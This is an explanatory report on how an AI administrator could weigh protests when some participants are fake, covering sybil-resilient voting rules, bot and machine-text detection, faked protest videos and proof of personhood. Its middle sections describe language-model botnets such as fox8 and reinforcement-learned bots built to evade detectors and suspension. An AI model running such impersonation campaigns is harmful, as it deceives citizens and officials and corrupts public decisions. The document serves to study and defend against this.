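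The theorem behind the abstract's claim that such a method "must perform k-times worse than the optimal policy" concerns only the worst case, and a method might do much better with the preferences people actually have. The researchers did not measure how often people lie. For a government with millions of citizens, the bound is so low that it gives no practical guarantee, and the useful question is which extra assumptions would improve it.

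Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on the median. It estimates how much each person values each feature of a policy, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median value for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates within those margins. Because the estimates are imperfect, a person can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as she makes more comparisons. With enough people and enough data from each, the chosen policy approaches the best one.

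These guarantees depend on two conditions that often fail in real politics. First, the system must be able to set every feature of a policy independently. A city with a fixed budget can't do this, because money spent on buses is not available for parks. Second, the median value must get close to the average as more people take part. If a policy slightly pleases most people and ruins a few, the median stays on the side of the majority however many people the administrator asks, so it doesn't reflect the harm to the few who have the most reason to protest.

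## How many fake participants can a rule tolerate before it stops hearing real ones?

A median or a majority vote can remove the reward for exaggeration, but fake participants can still swing the result. Researchers who study online voting have therefore asked how much protection a rule can give when some participants are fake and nobody knows which. Their theorems are about votes, so applying them to protest takes an extra step.

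### Safety and liveness

Fake participants can force through a change that real people oppose, or block one that real people want. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) sets a requirement against each. A rule has safety if fakes can't change the status quo against the wishes of real people, and liveness if real people can change the status quo despite the fakes. The paper assumes that detection may keep the number of fakes low but can't remove them all, so the rule has to cope with the rest.

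Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve alone. An administrator could be perfectly safe by never changing a policy, or perfectly live by giving in to every demand.

The status quo matters here because it is available whether or not anyone proposes it. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) gives the example of moving a hospital. If a government lets voters choose between several new sites but leaves the present site off the ballot, it has already decided that the hospital will move. The status quo is also a natural fallback for a rule that must handle fakes, because keeping it never breaks safety.

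Suppose that every real person votes, and that 300 of 1,000 participants are fake. The rule adds 300 imaginary votes for the status quo. If the fakes back a change, the imaginary votes cancel theirs, and the change wins only if most real people want it. If the fakes back the status quo, it has 600 votes, and the 700 real people can still outvote it. But with 350 fakes and 350 imaginary votes, the status quo would have 700 votes, and even a unanimous public of 650 would lose. Shahaf and colleagues proved that, as long as fakes make up less than a third of the participants, the rule can stop them from forcing a change that most real people oppose and still let real people make one.

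### Virtual votes when some people stay silent

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to include the many real people who don't vote. Its rule counts the votes, adds virtual votes for the status quo and lets the majority decide. Let s be the share of the whole population, fakes included, that is fake, and u the share that is real but doesn't vote.

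In a population of 1,000 with s = 15% and u = 20%, there are 150 fakes and 850 real people. If 200 of the real people stay silent and 650 vote, there are 800 votes in all. Under a plain majority, a change that the fakes support needs only 251 real votes to pass, by 401 to 399. Yet the 399 real opponents and the 200 silent people, 599 of the 850 real people, may all prefer the status quo.

With 350 virtual votes, the same change needs 426 real votes. That is a majority of the 850 real people, so most of the public supports the change even if every silent person opposes it. With fewer than 350 virtual votes, the rule would no longer be safe. With 500 or more, it would no longer be live, because the 650 real voters could not outvote 150 fakes and 500 virtual votes even if they all agreed. To be both safe and live, the rule therefore needs virtual votes equal to between 44% and 62% of the votes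 cast.

Liveness is a weak requirement, since a rule meets it even if real participants must be unanimous to get a change. At the lowest safe setting, 576 of the 650 real voters must agree to overcome fakes who support the status quo. In a choice between two options, virtual votes are equivalent to a supermajority requirement, which at this setting is more than 72% of the votes cast.

The method also works for choices along a scale, such as a budget. Suppose the flood-defence budget is now 4 million, and two invented districts, each claiming to want 20 million, join the five real ones. The median rises from 5 million to 6 million. If the administrator adds two virtual districts that want the present 4 million, the median returns to 5 million. If the invented districts had asked for zero instead, the result would be 4 million. Safety on a scale means that the budget stays between the status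 quo and the real districts' median, as it does in both cases.

With three or more options, virtual votes can fail even when everybody takes part. Suppose 400 people want option A, 350 want option B and 250 fakes also vote for B. Stopping B would take at least 600 virtual votes for the status quo, but the fakes could then block any change by voting for the status quo too, even if all 750 real people united. A supermajority rule still works here. If an option needs more than 65% of the votes to replace the status quo, B fails with 60%, and the 750 real people could still win by uniting. But if protesters split over remedies, this rule could leave in place a policy they all oppose.

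### Two situations that look identical

Meir and colleagues proved that a rule for choosing between a proposal and the status quo can be fully safe and live only if 3s + 2u is below 1. In the example, the sum is 0.85. The limit holds for every such rule because, above it, there are always two situations that produce the same votes but call for opposite decisions.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants are fake, 300 real people are silent and 500 real people vote, so that 3s + 2u is 1.2. In the first case, all 500 real voters want a change and the 200 fakes vote against it. The vote is 500 to 200, and liveness requires the change. In the second, 300 real voters and the 200 fakes vote for the change, the other 200 real voters vote against it, and the 300 silent people also oppose it. The vote is again 500 to 200, but only 300 of the 800 real people want the change, so safety requires the status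 quo. A rule based only on the votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

The formula comes from the same comparison. If every real person who votes wants a change, their share of the population is 1 − s − u. But an identical set of votes could include a share s cast by fakes, leaving 1 − 2s − u from real supporters. Safety requires this to be more than half of all real people, (1 − s) ÷ 2, which rearranges to 3s + 2u < 1.

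In the second situation, the silent people all disagreed with most of those who voted, which can't happen if the silent are a random sample of real people. The 300 to 200 split among the real voters would then suggest that about 480 of the 800 real people wanted the change, so making it would be right. Meir and colleagues show that the limit under this assumption is 3s + u < 1. The left side is now 0.9, so both requirements can hold. This limit means that fakes must cast less than a third of the votes, however few people vote. In a finite population the guarantee holds with high probability, which rises with the number of real voters.

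Virtual votes still help when the limit fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are fake and 600 real people are silent. Under a plain majority, the fakes could force through a change with the support of 151 real voters. With 299 virtual votes against the change, they would need 300. That is still less than a third of the 950 real people, but a change remains possible without the fakes, since the 350 real voters could just win if they all agreed.

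### What this implies for protest

Meir and colleagues write only about voting, so applying their limit to protest is an inference. Most people don't take part in most protests. Once half the population is silent, 2u reaches 1, so no rule based on turnout alone can be both fully safe and fully live, even with no fakes.

If 1,000 of a town's 10,000 adults march against a policy, and all the marchers are real, the other 9,000 may agree with them but be busy, or they may all like the policy. The administrator sees the same march in both cases. Liveness requires it to concede if those who take part are unanimous, and safety forbids it to concede if most people are content. Low participation is common even where taking part is easy. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted.

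Marchers usually care more than other people, as in Lohmann's model, and may also have more free time or live closer, so the people who stay home aren't a random sample. If they were, the administrator would have to worry only about fakes reaching a third of the crowd.

Protest can still be useful evidence. The turnouts that the administrator expected in the earlier examples are assumptions about what silent people think and why they are silent, and if they are roughly right, the administrator will usually decide well. But Meir and colleagues' theorem implies that the size of the crowd can't give the administrator a guarantee that holds in the worst case.

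The comparison with voting also has limits, and several of them make protest harder to interpret than a vote.

- **A march shows only one side.** A ballot records votes for the status quo, but people who like a policy seldom march for it. In the example of the town, nobody is counted in favour of the policy, and that would be true whether it had no supporters or 9,000.
- **The population is unclear.** An election organiser knows who is eligible and can work out how many stayed silent. The people entitled to object to a bypass might be those who live beside it, the whole town or everyone who drives through.
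- **The majority may be the wrong standard.** Safety protects the wishes of most real people. If a bypass takes more welfare from a few residents than it gives to many drivers, a perfectly safe rule would still build it.
- **A protest contains more than a number.** Protesters make claims that the administrator can check, such as that a well is contaminated. The proof covers only rules that see nothing except the votes, and a test of the water could distinguish two situations that looked the same from the square.

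An AI administrator would also have unusual control over the status quo. It could adopt a policy before people had time to object, and virtual votes would then protect that policy as the new status quo. Shapiro and Talmon worry about governments that leave the status quo off the ballot, and a government that could redefine the status quo at will would have a similar power.

The administrator would also find it hard to set the number of virtual votes. Meir and colleagues note that the share of silent voters in an election is easy to estimate but the share of fakes isn't, and they suggest checking a sample of voters. When the South Coast air district ran a similar check on its emails, too few people replied to show how many were false. Overestimating the share of fakes keeps a rule safe, but then more real people are needed to change anything.

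Delegation could reduce the problem of silence. Meir and colleagues study choices along a scale, with each silent person passing her vote to the participant whose position is closest to hers. If the voters are a random sample, very few are needed, and the rule again works as long as fakes make up less than a third of the whole population. A carer who can't march could similarly name a tenants' association to speak for her. Meir and colleagues admit that their model may be unrealistic. The administrator would still have to check that the people behind each delegated vote existed.

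### Rules under which nobody gains from a fake

A rule can be safe and still give fakes some influence. In the example with 350 virtual votes, a change needs 426 real supporters if the fakes back it and 576 if they oppose it. A stricter requirement is that a rule be "false-name-proof", meaning that nobody can ever gain by taking part under an extra name.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study a mild version of false-name-proofness, which rules out only gains from casting the same vote again. Their example is someone who keeps refreshing a web page and choosing the same option. They also require that nobody does better by staying away. Together, these conditions mean that a second identical vote can never change the result. If it improved the result for people with that opinion, one of them could gain by faking it, and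 if it made the result worse for them, an honest second voter with the same opinion would do better to stay away.

The rule can therefore consider which opinions exist but not how many people hold each of them. One protester would count as much as a million who agreed with her. In a choice between keeping a policy and repealing it, a rule that used no lotteries and didn't ignore everybody would have to repeal the policy either whenever anyone objected to it or only when nobody defended it.

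Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a related theorem from 2024 about choosing any number of items from a list, such as projects for a town to fund. If nobody's opinion of one project depends on the others, a rule that discourages both lies and repeated votes must fund each project either when at least one person wants it or only when everyone does. But people may care about combinations, for example by wanting a tram or a bus lane but not both. They prove that no rule can then discourage both lies and repeated votes while treating projects alike, being able to choose any combination and looking only at each voter's favourite combination.

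Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* covers rules that may use chance, treat all options alike and never let anyone gain from extra votes of any kind. Every such rule has the same form. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random, and if every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If even one voter disagrees, the rule flips a coin between the two.

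With two options, the best such rule follows a unanimous vote and otherwise flips a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that it would flip a coin even after a vote of 100 to 1. An administrator could avoid the coin by favouring the status quo, but the rule would still have to ignore any votes beyond the first on each side, because the argument about a second identical vote applies even when the rule treats the options differently. The requirement also covers only people who already have a vote, so an outsider could turn a unanimous protest into a coin flip by creating a single fake opponent.

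### What happens when each fake has a price

These results assume extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer studied what happens if a person's first vote is free but each extra vote costs a share c of what winning is worth to them. They found the rule that follows the votes most closely without giving anyone a reason to cast extra ones. Under this rule, an option with all the votes always wins. Otherwise, the leading option's chance of winning is 50% plus c for every vote of its lead, up to 100%.

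If c is 10%, an option that leads by one vote wins 60% of the time, and one that leads by five always wins. A fake vote can add at most 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, and that gain is worth no more than the fake costs. As the number of voters grows, close votes become rarer, so the probability that the rule chooses the majority's option approaches 100%. People's costs can differ, as long as nobody's is below c.

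A fake has to cost a lot compared with the stakes, and for organised interests it often doesn't. The broadband industry's fake comments to the FCC, for example, cost it about 50 cents each. For an organisation that stood to gain $50 million, that would be a hundred-millionth of the prize, so the rule could be certain to follow the majority only if the majority led by at least 50 million votes.

If a thousand supporters split the price of one fake, each pays a thousandth, but all of them benefit if their side wins. To make this unprofitable, Wagman and Conitzer's second rule has to reduce the effect of each additional vote as the group grows. If the leading side already has k votes, one more can add only c ÷ k to its chance of winning. The table shows how often the leading side would win under the best rule in each case, with c at 10%.

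| Votes for each side | Fakes are free | Each person pays for her own fakes | Supporters share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 67 to 33 | 50% | 100% | 57% |
| 52 to 48 | 50% | 90% | 51% |

More voters don't help when supporters share the cost of extra identities. Wagman and Conitzer proved that if c is 10% and each side has between a third and two thirds of the support, the rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows. This case is more relevant to protest, because organisers pool money and everyone they represent benefits from a concession. Charging for identities would work best against a lone person with a few spare accounts.

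The model also assumes that everyone already has one account and that only extra accounts take money or effort, but joining a march takes some of either from everyone. Wagman and Conitzer note that when even the first vote takes money or effort, no rule can ensure that everybody is better off taking part. Making a protest harder or more expensive to join would therefore deter some real people along with the fakes, as in the turnout models.

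### Limiting what each participant can do

The administrator could instead accept that fakes will have some effect, and limit it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, consider a system that collects scores for many items, such as online videos, from people who each score only a few. Their method has bounded influence, meaning that removing any one person changes an item's score by at most a set amount, L. Ten fakes can therefore shift the score by at most ten times L.

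An ordinary average doesn't limit one person's influence, because that person can report an enormous harm. The median doesn't limit it either. If 500 people report a harm of −10 and 500 report none, one extra report can move the median to either −10 or 0. When no real person has commented on an obscure regulation, one fake participant sets the score under either method. Bounded influence is most useful in that case, because the fake participant could move the score by only L.

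One of Allouah and colleagues' methods adds a penalty to the median for moving away from zero:

score = the value z that minimises z² ÷ 2L + the sum of the distances between z and each report

Each report pulls the score towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. The penalty pulls the score back towards zero, which for the administrator would mean that the policy does no harm. If several people report the same harm, the score moves by L for each of them until it reaches the harm they report. With L = 0.1, this gives:

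| Reports | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 person reports −10 | −0.1 |
| 10 people report −1 | −1 |
| 10 people report −10 | −1 |
| 100 people report −10 | −10 |
| 10 people report −10 and 10 report 0 | 0 |

Ten fakes would move the score as far as ten real people, so changing the limit, L, changes how much the administrator learns from both groups. If the administrator raised the limit to 1, ten real victims could move the score to −10, but so could ten fakes. If it lowered the limit to 0.01, ten fakes could move the score by only 0.1, but it would take a thousand victims to reach −10.

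Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, also deals with a form of exaggeration. Some people call every inconvenience a disaster, while others are mild about everything. Mehestan first rescales each person's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then compares how different people scored the same items to put everyone on a common scale. A habitual complainer therefore has less effect on any one score. But after rescaling, someone badly hurt by every policy may look the same as a habitual complainer. The paper also leaves open whether people could gain by misreporting their scores.

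Even when everyone agrees, a tighter limit means that the paper's proof requires more participants to recover their shared opinion. The required number is proportional to 1 ÷ L, so halving L doubles it. Allouah and colleagues also conjecture that no method with bounded influence can always recover the majority's opinion when people score only some of the items.

In a test of Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items, a limit of 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate than no limit when there were no malicious voters, and more accurate when there were some. All the honest voters had the same underlying opinions, so the test doesn't show how the method would treat a minority whose experience differs from everyone else's. The limit applies to each item separately, so a person with a hundred fake accounts could move the scores of a thousand policies by up to 10 each.

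### Small groups with serious harm

Bounded influence disadvantages small groups that a policy harms badly. Suppose a reservoir will flood a village of 30 people, who all honestly report −10, and the administrator reconsiders a policy when its score reaches −5. If each person can move the score by at most 0.1, the villagers can move it only to −3, even if they each report −1,000. Fifty people with a complaint half as serious could reach −5, and so could an organiser with fifty fake accounts.

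Honest reports from other people could leave the village with even less. If 30 people in a nearby city truthfully reported that the reservoir did them no harm, the score would return to zero. The administrator could ask only people the reservoir affects, but it would first have to decide who they were, and the organiser's accounts would claim to live in the village.

Averaging would take severity into account, and Allouah and colleagues also designed an average that limits each participant's influence. With a limit of 0.1 and reports between −10 and 10, it is guaranteed to equal the ordinary average when there are at least 800 participants. If 30 of 800 people reported −10 and the rest reported 0, the score would be about −0.4, closer to zero than the −3 the villagers could reach by themselves, because an average spreads their loss over everyone who responds.

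Virtual votes have a similar effect, since a village of 30 can't outvote a city whatever it stands to lose. Both methods resist fakes by favoring a default result unless enough people oppose it, and a small group never has enough people. The general version of Allouah and colleagues' method lets some people's reports count more than others'. If each villager counted as four people, the village could move the score to −10. But each fake villager would also count as four, so the extra weight would help only if the administrator could confirm who lived there.

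## Can fake protesters be told apart from real ones?

The virtual-vote rules work only while fakes make up a limited share of participants, and the administrator has to estimate that share to set the rules. Detecting fakes would help keep the share down and make it easier to estimate. Each detection method relies on one sign of fakery, such as a suspicious account, synchronised posting or machine-written text. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on social media accounts, few of which were used for protest, so the results may not carry over to dissent aimed at a government.

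### Scoring accounts one at a time

A bot detector usually scores an account by how closely it resembles known bots. Botometer, developed partly by researchers at Indiana University, scores accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and contacts. It learned from accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, so it works best on the kinds of bots that existed at the time.

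In 2023, Menczer's group found fox8, a new kind of botnet run by ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, ran the bot detector Botometer on its 1,140 accounts, and it did not flag nearly all of them, since they scored below 2.5, the cut-off for a likely bot. The accounts posted stolen selfies and mixed original posts with replies and reposts. Yang and Menczer say that even human experts could not easily tell whether an account was a bot by inspecting that account alone.

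Detectors can instead judge an account by its history, which is harder to change than its posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested this on 2,432 older Twitter accounts that people had labelled by hand. The detectors were compared by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector that used features such as account age and follower counts reached 0.98, compared with 0.83 for one that used the text of a post and the profile description. When Katyal edited the bots' posts to look more human, the text-based detector got worse and the history-based one barely changed.

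The data may have made the task too easy, because nearly half of the humans had verified badges, which Twitter then gave mainly to well-known people. The bots' accounts were also much younger, averaging 1,429 days compared with 2,420 for the humans. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, so their age would have made them look more human. Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts, steal real ones or build up a history slowly.

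This method catches crude fakes, but the real protesters it wrongly flags are probably newcomers. A patient who opens her first account to protest against the closure of her clinic has no followers, no history and perhaps no profile picture, so her account looks like a new bot's.

Language models have made the problem harder. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on older Twitter data and tested them on simulated networks of accounts controlled by language models. On three existing simulations, a detector that relied on text was right 51% to 68% of the time, and one that also analysed how accounts were connected was right 83% to 90% of the time. When the researchers built a network whose links looked more human, the second detector's accuracy fell to 72%. Half the accounts in this last test were bots, so guessing would have been right 50% of the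 time.

Bots can also adapt to a detector. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 recruited participants and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding suspension. Ready-made detectors classified between 38% and 56% of accounts correctly. The participants' pooled reports reached 64.5%, but this was calculated by giving more weight to the people who proved the best judges in the same experiment. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots.

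The detectors improved when the researchers retrained them on accounts from the experiment, and combining them with human reports worked better than either alone. But a government facing a new campaign would have to identify some of the campaign's bots before it could retrain the detectors.

### Signs of a common organiser

Accounts that look real individually may still look suspicious as a group. The fox8 bots each had about 14 followers within their network, whereas follower counts normally vary widely. A pair of fox8 bots was about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of ordinary accounts that had posted about AI. Many of the bots linked to the same three websites, which were made to look like news outlets.

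No single accuracy figure describes this method. Yang and Menczer note that it can be very precise in a particular case but tends to transfer poorly, because each study defines similarity in its own way. The simplest version matches the wording of posts, and machine paraphrase defeats it. Menczer argues in Salon that accounts with a shared objective can often still be detected by their timing, their movement through the network and the way their story develops. But he adds that researchers no longer have access to the platform data needed to find these patterns. An administrator might be able to demand this data, but it would then also see who organises with whom.

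The timing of complaints can be strong evidence that they have a common cause, but it cannot identify that cause on its own. Suppose 1,000 residents each post one complaint at a random moment during a week. That is about one complaint every ten minutes, so forty in the same minute would almost certainly have a common cause. The cause could be one person running forty accounts, a union that had just texted its members, or an item on the local news.

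### Machine-written text

Other detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a message. Yang and Menczer tried two of them on fox8's posts. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave probabilities near zero even to posts in which ChatGPT had announced that it was an AI language model. OpenAI's detector did better on those posts, but OpenAI later withdrew it as unreliable.

Newer detectors are much better, at least on messages like those they were trained on. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had language models impersonate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on pairs of real and imitated messages. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.97 on new messages from the same collection. On fox8's posts, which came from a different source, none of their detectors scored above 0.72.

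Two detectors from other research groups had a larger gap, scoring 0.97 and 0.999 on data similar to their training data but only 0.58 and 0.62 on fox8. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that overlap between training and test data can inflate bot detectors' reported performance.

Averaging the scores of all an account's messages makes detection much more accurate, because it combines the weak evidence from each message. With this method, one of Trokhymovych and colleagues' detectors scored 0.99 on fox8 accounts, and about 0.97 with only twenty messages from each. They caution that fox8 dates from 2023 and that its bots revealed themselves as bots, so current bots may be much harder to catch. In their own tests, detection was less accurate for short messages and for text from the larger of two language models.

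Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, had GPT-4 write comments in place of real users in Reddit threads about the 2016 American election. They informally inspected random samples and found the two kinds hard to tell apart. Simple statistics, such as sentence length, also differed little. They then converted each comment into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and averaged these for each user. Using these averages, a simple classifier identified about 99% of the real users and almost never labelled a generated user as real. Its training data came from the same model and prompts, so it might do worse on comments from a different model.

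Both successes depend on having many messages from each account, but a protester may send only one. A petition signature contains no text, and someone who writes to a regulator about a new rule may never write again. When there is only one message, the results for single messages apply.

Machine-written text is also weak evidence that a protester is fake. Yang and Menczer found fox8 by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model". When they examined 100 of the 9,112 accounts that used it, about 76 seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

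### How many of the flagged accounts belong to real people?

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many real people if fakes are rare. Suppose 10,000 accounts support an online protest, 10% of them are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fake accounts and 450 of the 9,000 real ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to real people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common fakes are.

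| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Real people as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

Researchers often test detectors on data in which half the accounts are bots, as in the bottom row. Yang and Menczer used OpenAI's text detector to build an account-level test that separated fox8 bots from an equal number of humans fairly well. But when they applied it to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the rest had posted only one or two very short messages, and both "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off.

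Checking the flagged accounts with a second detector could help. If it were also right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about 23 of the 450 real people would fail both tests. But two detectors may make mistakes about the same people, such as those with new accounts and few posts.

The administrator can estimate how many accounts are fake without deciding which ones are. In the 10% example, the detector flags 14% of all accounts. It would flag 5% if everyone were real and 95% if everyone were fake. Since 14% is a tenth of the way from 5% to 95%, about a tenth of the accounts are fake. The administrator could use this estimate to set the number of virtual votes or subtract the fakes from the total.

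The estimate is accurate only if the assumed error rates are. Suppose everyone in the protest is real, but the detector wrongly flags 14% of them because many write short messages or use a language it handles badly. The administrator would again see 1,400 flagged accounts and would wrongly subtract 1,000 real people.

Punishing individuals requires much stronger evidence than estimating how many protesters are fake. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans, and that a person should review any decision to punish an account.

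### Did the street protest take place?

Street protests are harder to fake than accounts, but an administrator that learned about them from videos could be misled by footage of one that never happened. In September 2026 fact-checkers at the broadcaster Euronews exposed AI-made TikTok videos of protests in European cities. Jauns.lv's *Protesti, kuru nemaz nebija* ("Protests that never were") reports that some had more than 300,000 views. In a video aimed at Portugal, a supposed reporter held a microphone with the logo of the public broadcaster RTP, but the graphics resembled those of another channel. RTP said that she didn't work there. The video also showed a building behind her where the river Tagus flows.

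The Polish news agency PAP exposed a similar video of Warsaw, in which a reporter spoke from a balcony above a crowd. The captions contained errors, the placards were illegible and the protesters had no clear demand. Several accounts had posted the same clip, and the most popular copy had more than 204,000 views. PAP's fact-checkers also used an AI-image detector, which supported their suspicions, but much of the evidence came from ordinary checks like these.

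Some viewers believed the Euronews examples even though TikTok had labelled them as AI-generated. in.gr's *Ο ξεσηκωμός των αγροτών στη Γαλλία και η άνοδος της ψηφιακής παραπληροφόρησης* (2026) reports that fake videos of farmers circulated during real farmers' protests, and that their AI notices were often lost when other accounts reposted the clips.

A fake crowd can also provoke real dissent. Mixnews' *В соцсетях распространяются фальшивые видео массовых протестов по Европе* (2026) reports that commenters on the TikTok videos called on politicians to deal with migration. An administrator that correctly rejected a video might still receive sincere complaints from people who had believed it. The source of the videos remains unclear, though Таралеж's *Хиляди протестират, но протест няма* reports that there was no evidence that political parties had made them.

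Software that recognises AI-made images can't settle whether a protest took place. WITNESS, a human rights and technology organisation, reviewed more than 40 real cases and could not get reliable results from detection tools in 36% of them, for reasons such as poor video quality. Genuine footage can also mislead. Delfi Forte's *TikTokis levivad võltsitud videod Saksa paremäärmusliku erakonna toetajate kogunemistest* describes clips presented as showing hundreds of thousands of people rallying for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Many contained real footage of other events, and one seems to have come from a march against the far right in Hamburg.

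A post can correctly identify a crowd and its location but misstate what the protesters want. Politis' *Fake news φιλορωσικής προπαγάνδας εντόπισε ο Γαλλικός τηλεοπτικός σταθμός TF1* reports on posts that used footage of Greek demonstrations about the Tempi rail disaster and claimed that the marchers wanted their government to change its policy on Ukraine.

A government can check a street protest better than most viewers can. It can ask people who work nearby, compare the video with maps, and see whether buses were diverted or trains were unusually full. A real march of 50,000 people leaves physical traces that a faked video doesn't. Checking events on the ground is probably the most dependable of these methods, although its error rate can't be calculated from fact-checkers' successes, because nobody knows how many fakes they missed.

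Checking that a crowd is real establishes only that people gathered. Digi24's *Proteste false, consecințe reale* describes a gathering in Barcelona that about twenty TikTok accounts promoted with a message borrowed from a French student movement. Posts calling for better public schools led to a private chat with instructions about looting. Police arrested 130 young people, and 14 officers were injured. Any check would have confirmed that the crowd was real, but the organisers, who are still unidentified, did not want what the posts called for.

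### Why real people with supplied text pass every test

All these methods have trouble with cyborg propaganda, in which real people post messages that a central system wrote for them. Suppose a campaign app sends a resident a caption against a new tax, and she posts it. Her account has years of holiday photographs and arguments about football, so a bot score won't flag it. The app writes a different caption for each user, so matching the wording doesn't link their posts. Users post whenever they open the app, so the posts are spread out in time. If she also attends a march, confirming that it took place won't reveal the app's role.

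A text detector might recognise that software wrote the resident's post, but it would also flag a neighbour's own complaint if a chatbot had polished it. Averaging over the resident's account wouldn't help, because she wrote most of its posts herself. Analysing the network might show that she and four thousand others took up the same argument in the same week, but a union's members would do the same after a meeting.

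Better detection software might not solve this, because the campaign is misleading due to its hidden organiser, and the posts that detectors examine need not contain any trace of one. Evidence of the organiser is more likely to be found in the app's instructions, its payments and the memories of people who received the messages. The South Coast air district asked the supposed senders directly, and only five replied.

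### Proving that someone is a person

The administrator could ask participants to show that they are real instead of searching for fakes. Proof of personhood is any method of showing that a participant is a human being who has not already taken part under another name, and it doesn't have to reveal who she is. The points below are based on how such schemes work, because there is little experience of using them for protest.

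An authority has to make sure that each person enrols only once. It can check a passport or national identity number, which is simple but depends on a reliable state register. It can require people to enrol in person, which makes a thousand false enrolments much more work than a thousand false accounts. One version of this is a pseudonym party, where everyone enrols at the same hour in different places. Nobody can be in two places at once, so each person gets only one token and nobody has to give a name. The authority can also use biometrics. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before.

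Enrolment alone would let the authority connect a person with everything she signs. A privacy-preserving credential can prevent this:

1. When a resident enrols, her phone creates a secret number. The authority checks that she hasn't enrolled before and adds a scrambled version of the number to a public list.
2. When she signs a petition, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that she holds the secret behind one of the entries, without revealing which entry it is.
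3. The phone also sends a code that it calculates from her secret number and the name of the petition.

If she signs the same petition again, her phone produces the same code, so the administrator counts her once. For a different petition, it produces a different code, and nobody without her secret number can tell that both codes are hers. The administrator might learn that 3,000 enrolled residents object to the bypass without learning any of their names.

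### Borrowed credentials

A credential shows that a real person enrolled, but somebody else may be using it. Its owner can sell it, lend it to an organiser or give it to a relative who handles her paperwork. The administrator could make a sold credential useless by requiring a new face or iris scan for every signature, but an organiser could still pay the owner to scan her face and sign.

Proof of personhood therefore makes fakes more expensive without eliminating them. In the earlier example of an organisation with $50 million at stake, raising the price of a fake from 50 cents to $20 would cut the lead that the majority needs under Wagman and Conitzer's rule from 50 million votes to 1.25 million, which is still more than the population of most towns.

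Credentials also limit how many signatures an organiser can obtain. In a town with 10,000 adults, a petition can have at most 10,000 signatures, whatever the organiser's budget. An organiser who wants 3,000 false signatures has to approach thousands of residents, any of whom might tell a journalist, whereas a bot farm needs only one discreet operator. These limits don't affect cyborg propaganda, since everyone who takes part could enrol honestly and sign once.

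### Who cannot enrol, and who will not

Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and others have no smartphone or can't travel to an enrolment office. Undocumented migrants may fear that applying will lead to deportation. Some eye conditions make an iris scan difficult. The people a policy harms may be the least able to take part. Some disabled people can't march against a benefit cut, and homeless people who object to a cut in services may have no document with an address.

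Excluding them also weakens the voting rules, because each person who can't enrol adds to the number who are silent. In the earlier example, 650 of 850 real people voted alongside 150 fakes, and a rule could still be both safe and live. If a check removed all 150 fakes but also kept away 225 of the real voters, half the real population would be silent, and by Meir and colleagues' limit no rule could be guaranteed to be both safe and live.

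Other people could enrol but may be afraid to register with the government they are protesting against, even if it promises not to link their names to their signatures. They would have to trust mathematics they can't check and software that the government may have commissioned. In 2019, some protesters in Hong Kong queued to buy metro tickets with cash, because records from their usual travel cards could have shown they were near a demonstration.

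Some of these fears would be reasonable even if the system worked as designed. If the police seized her phone and extracted the secret number, they could recalculate her code for every petition and see which ones she had signed. In a hamlet with twelve enrolled adults, if a petition had twelve signatures, anyone could tell that all of them had signed. If the credential had no use except protest, enrolling would itself be a sign of dissent. People would be safer if they also needed it for something routine, such as borrowing library books.

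Whoever issues the credentials can also influence the count. If the administrator ran enrolment, it could turn critics away or invent residents who liked its policies, and a privacy system that hid people's identities would make the invented ones harder to find. An independent issuer would reduce that danger. Having several issuers would help people who distrusted one of them, but one person could then collect a credential from each. To prevent this, the issuers would have to compare records, which would recreate the central register that people feared.

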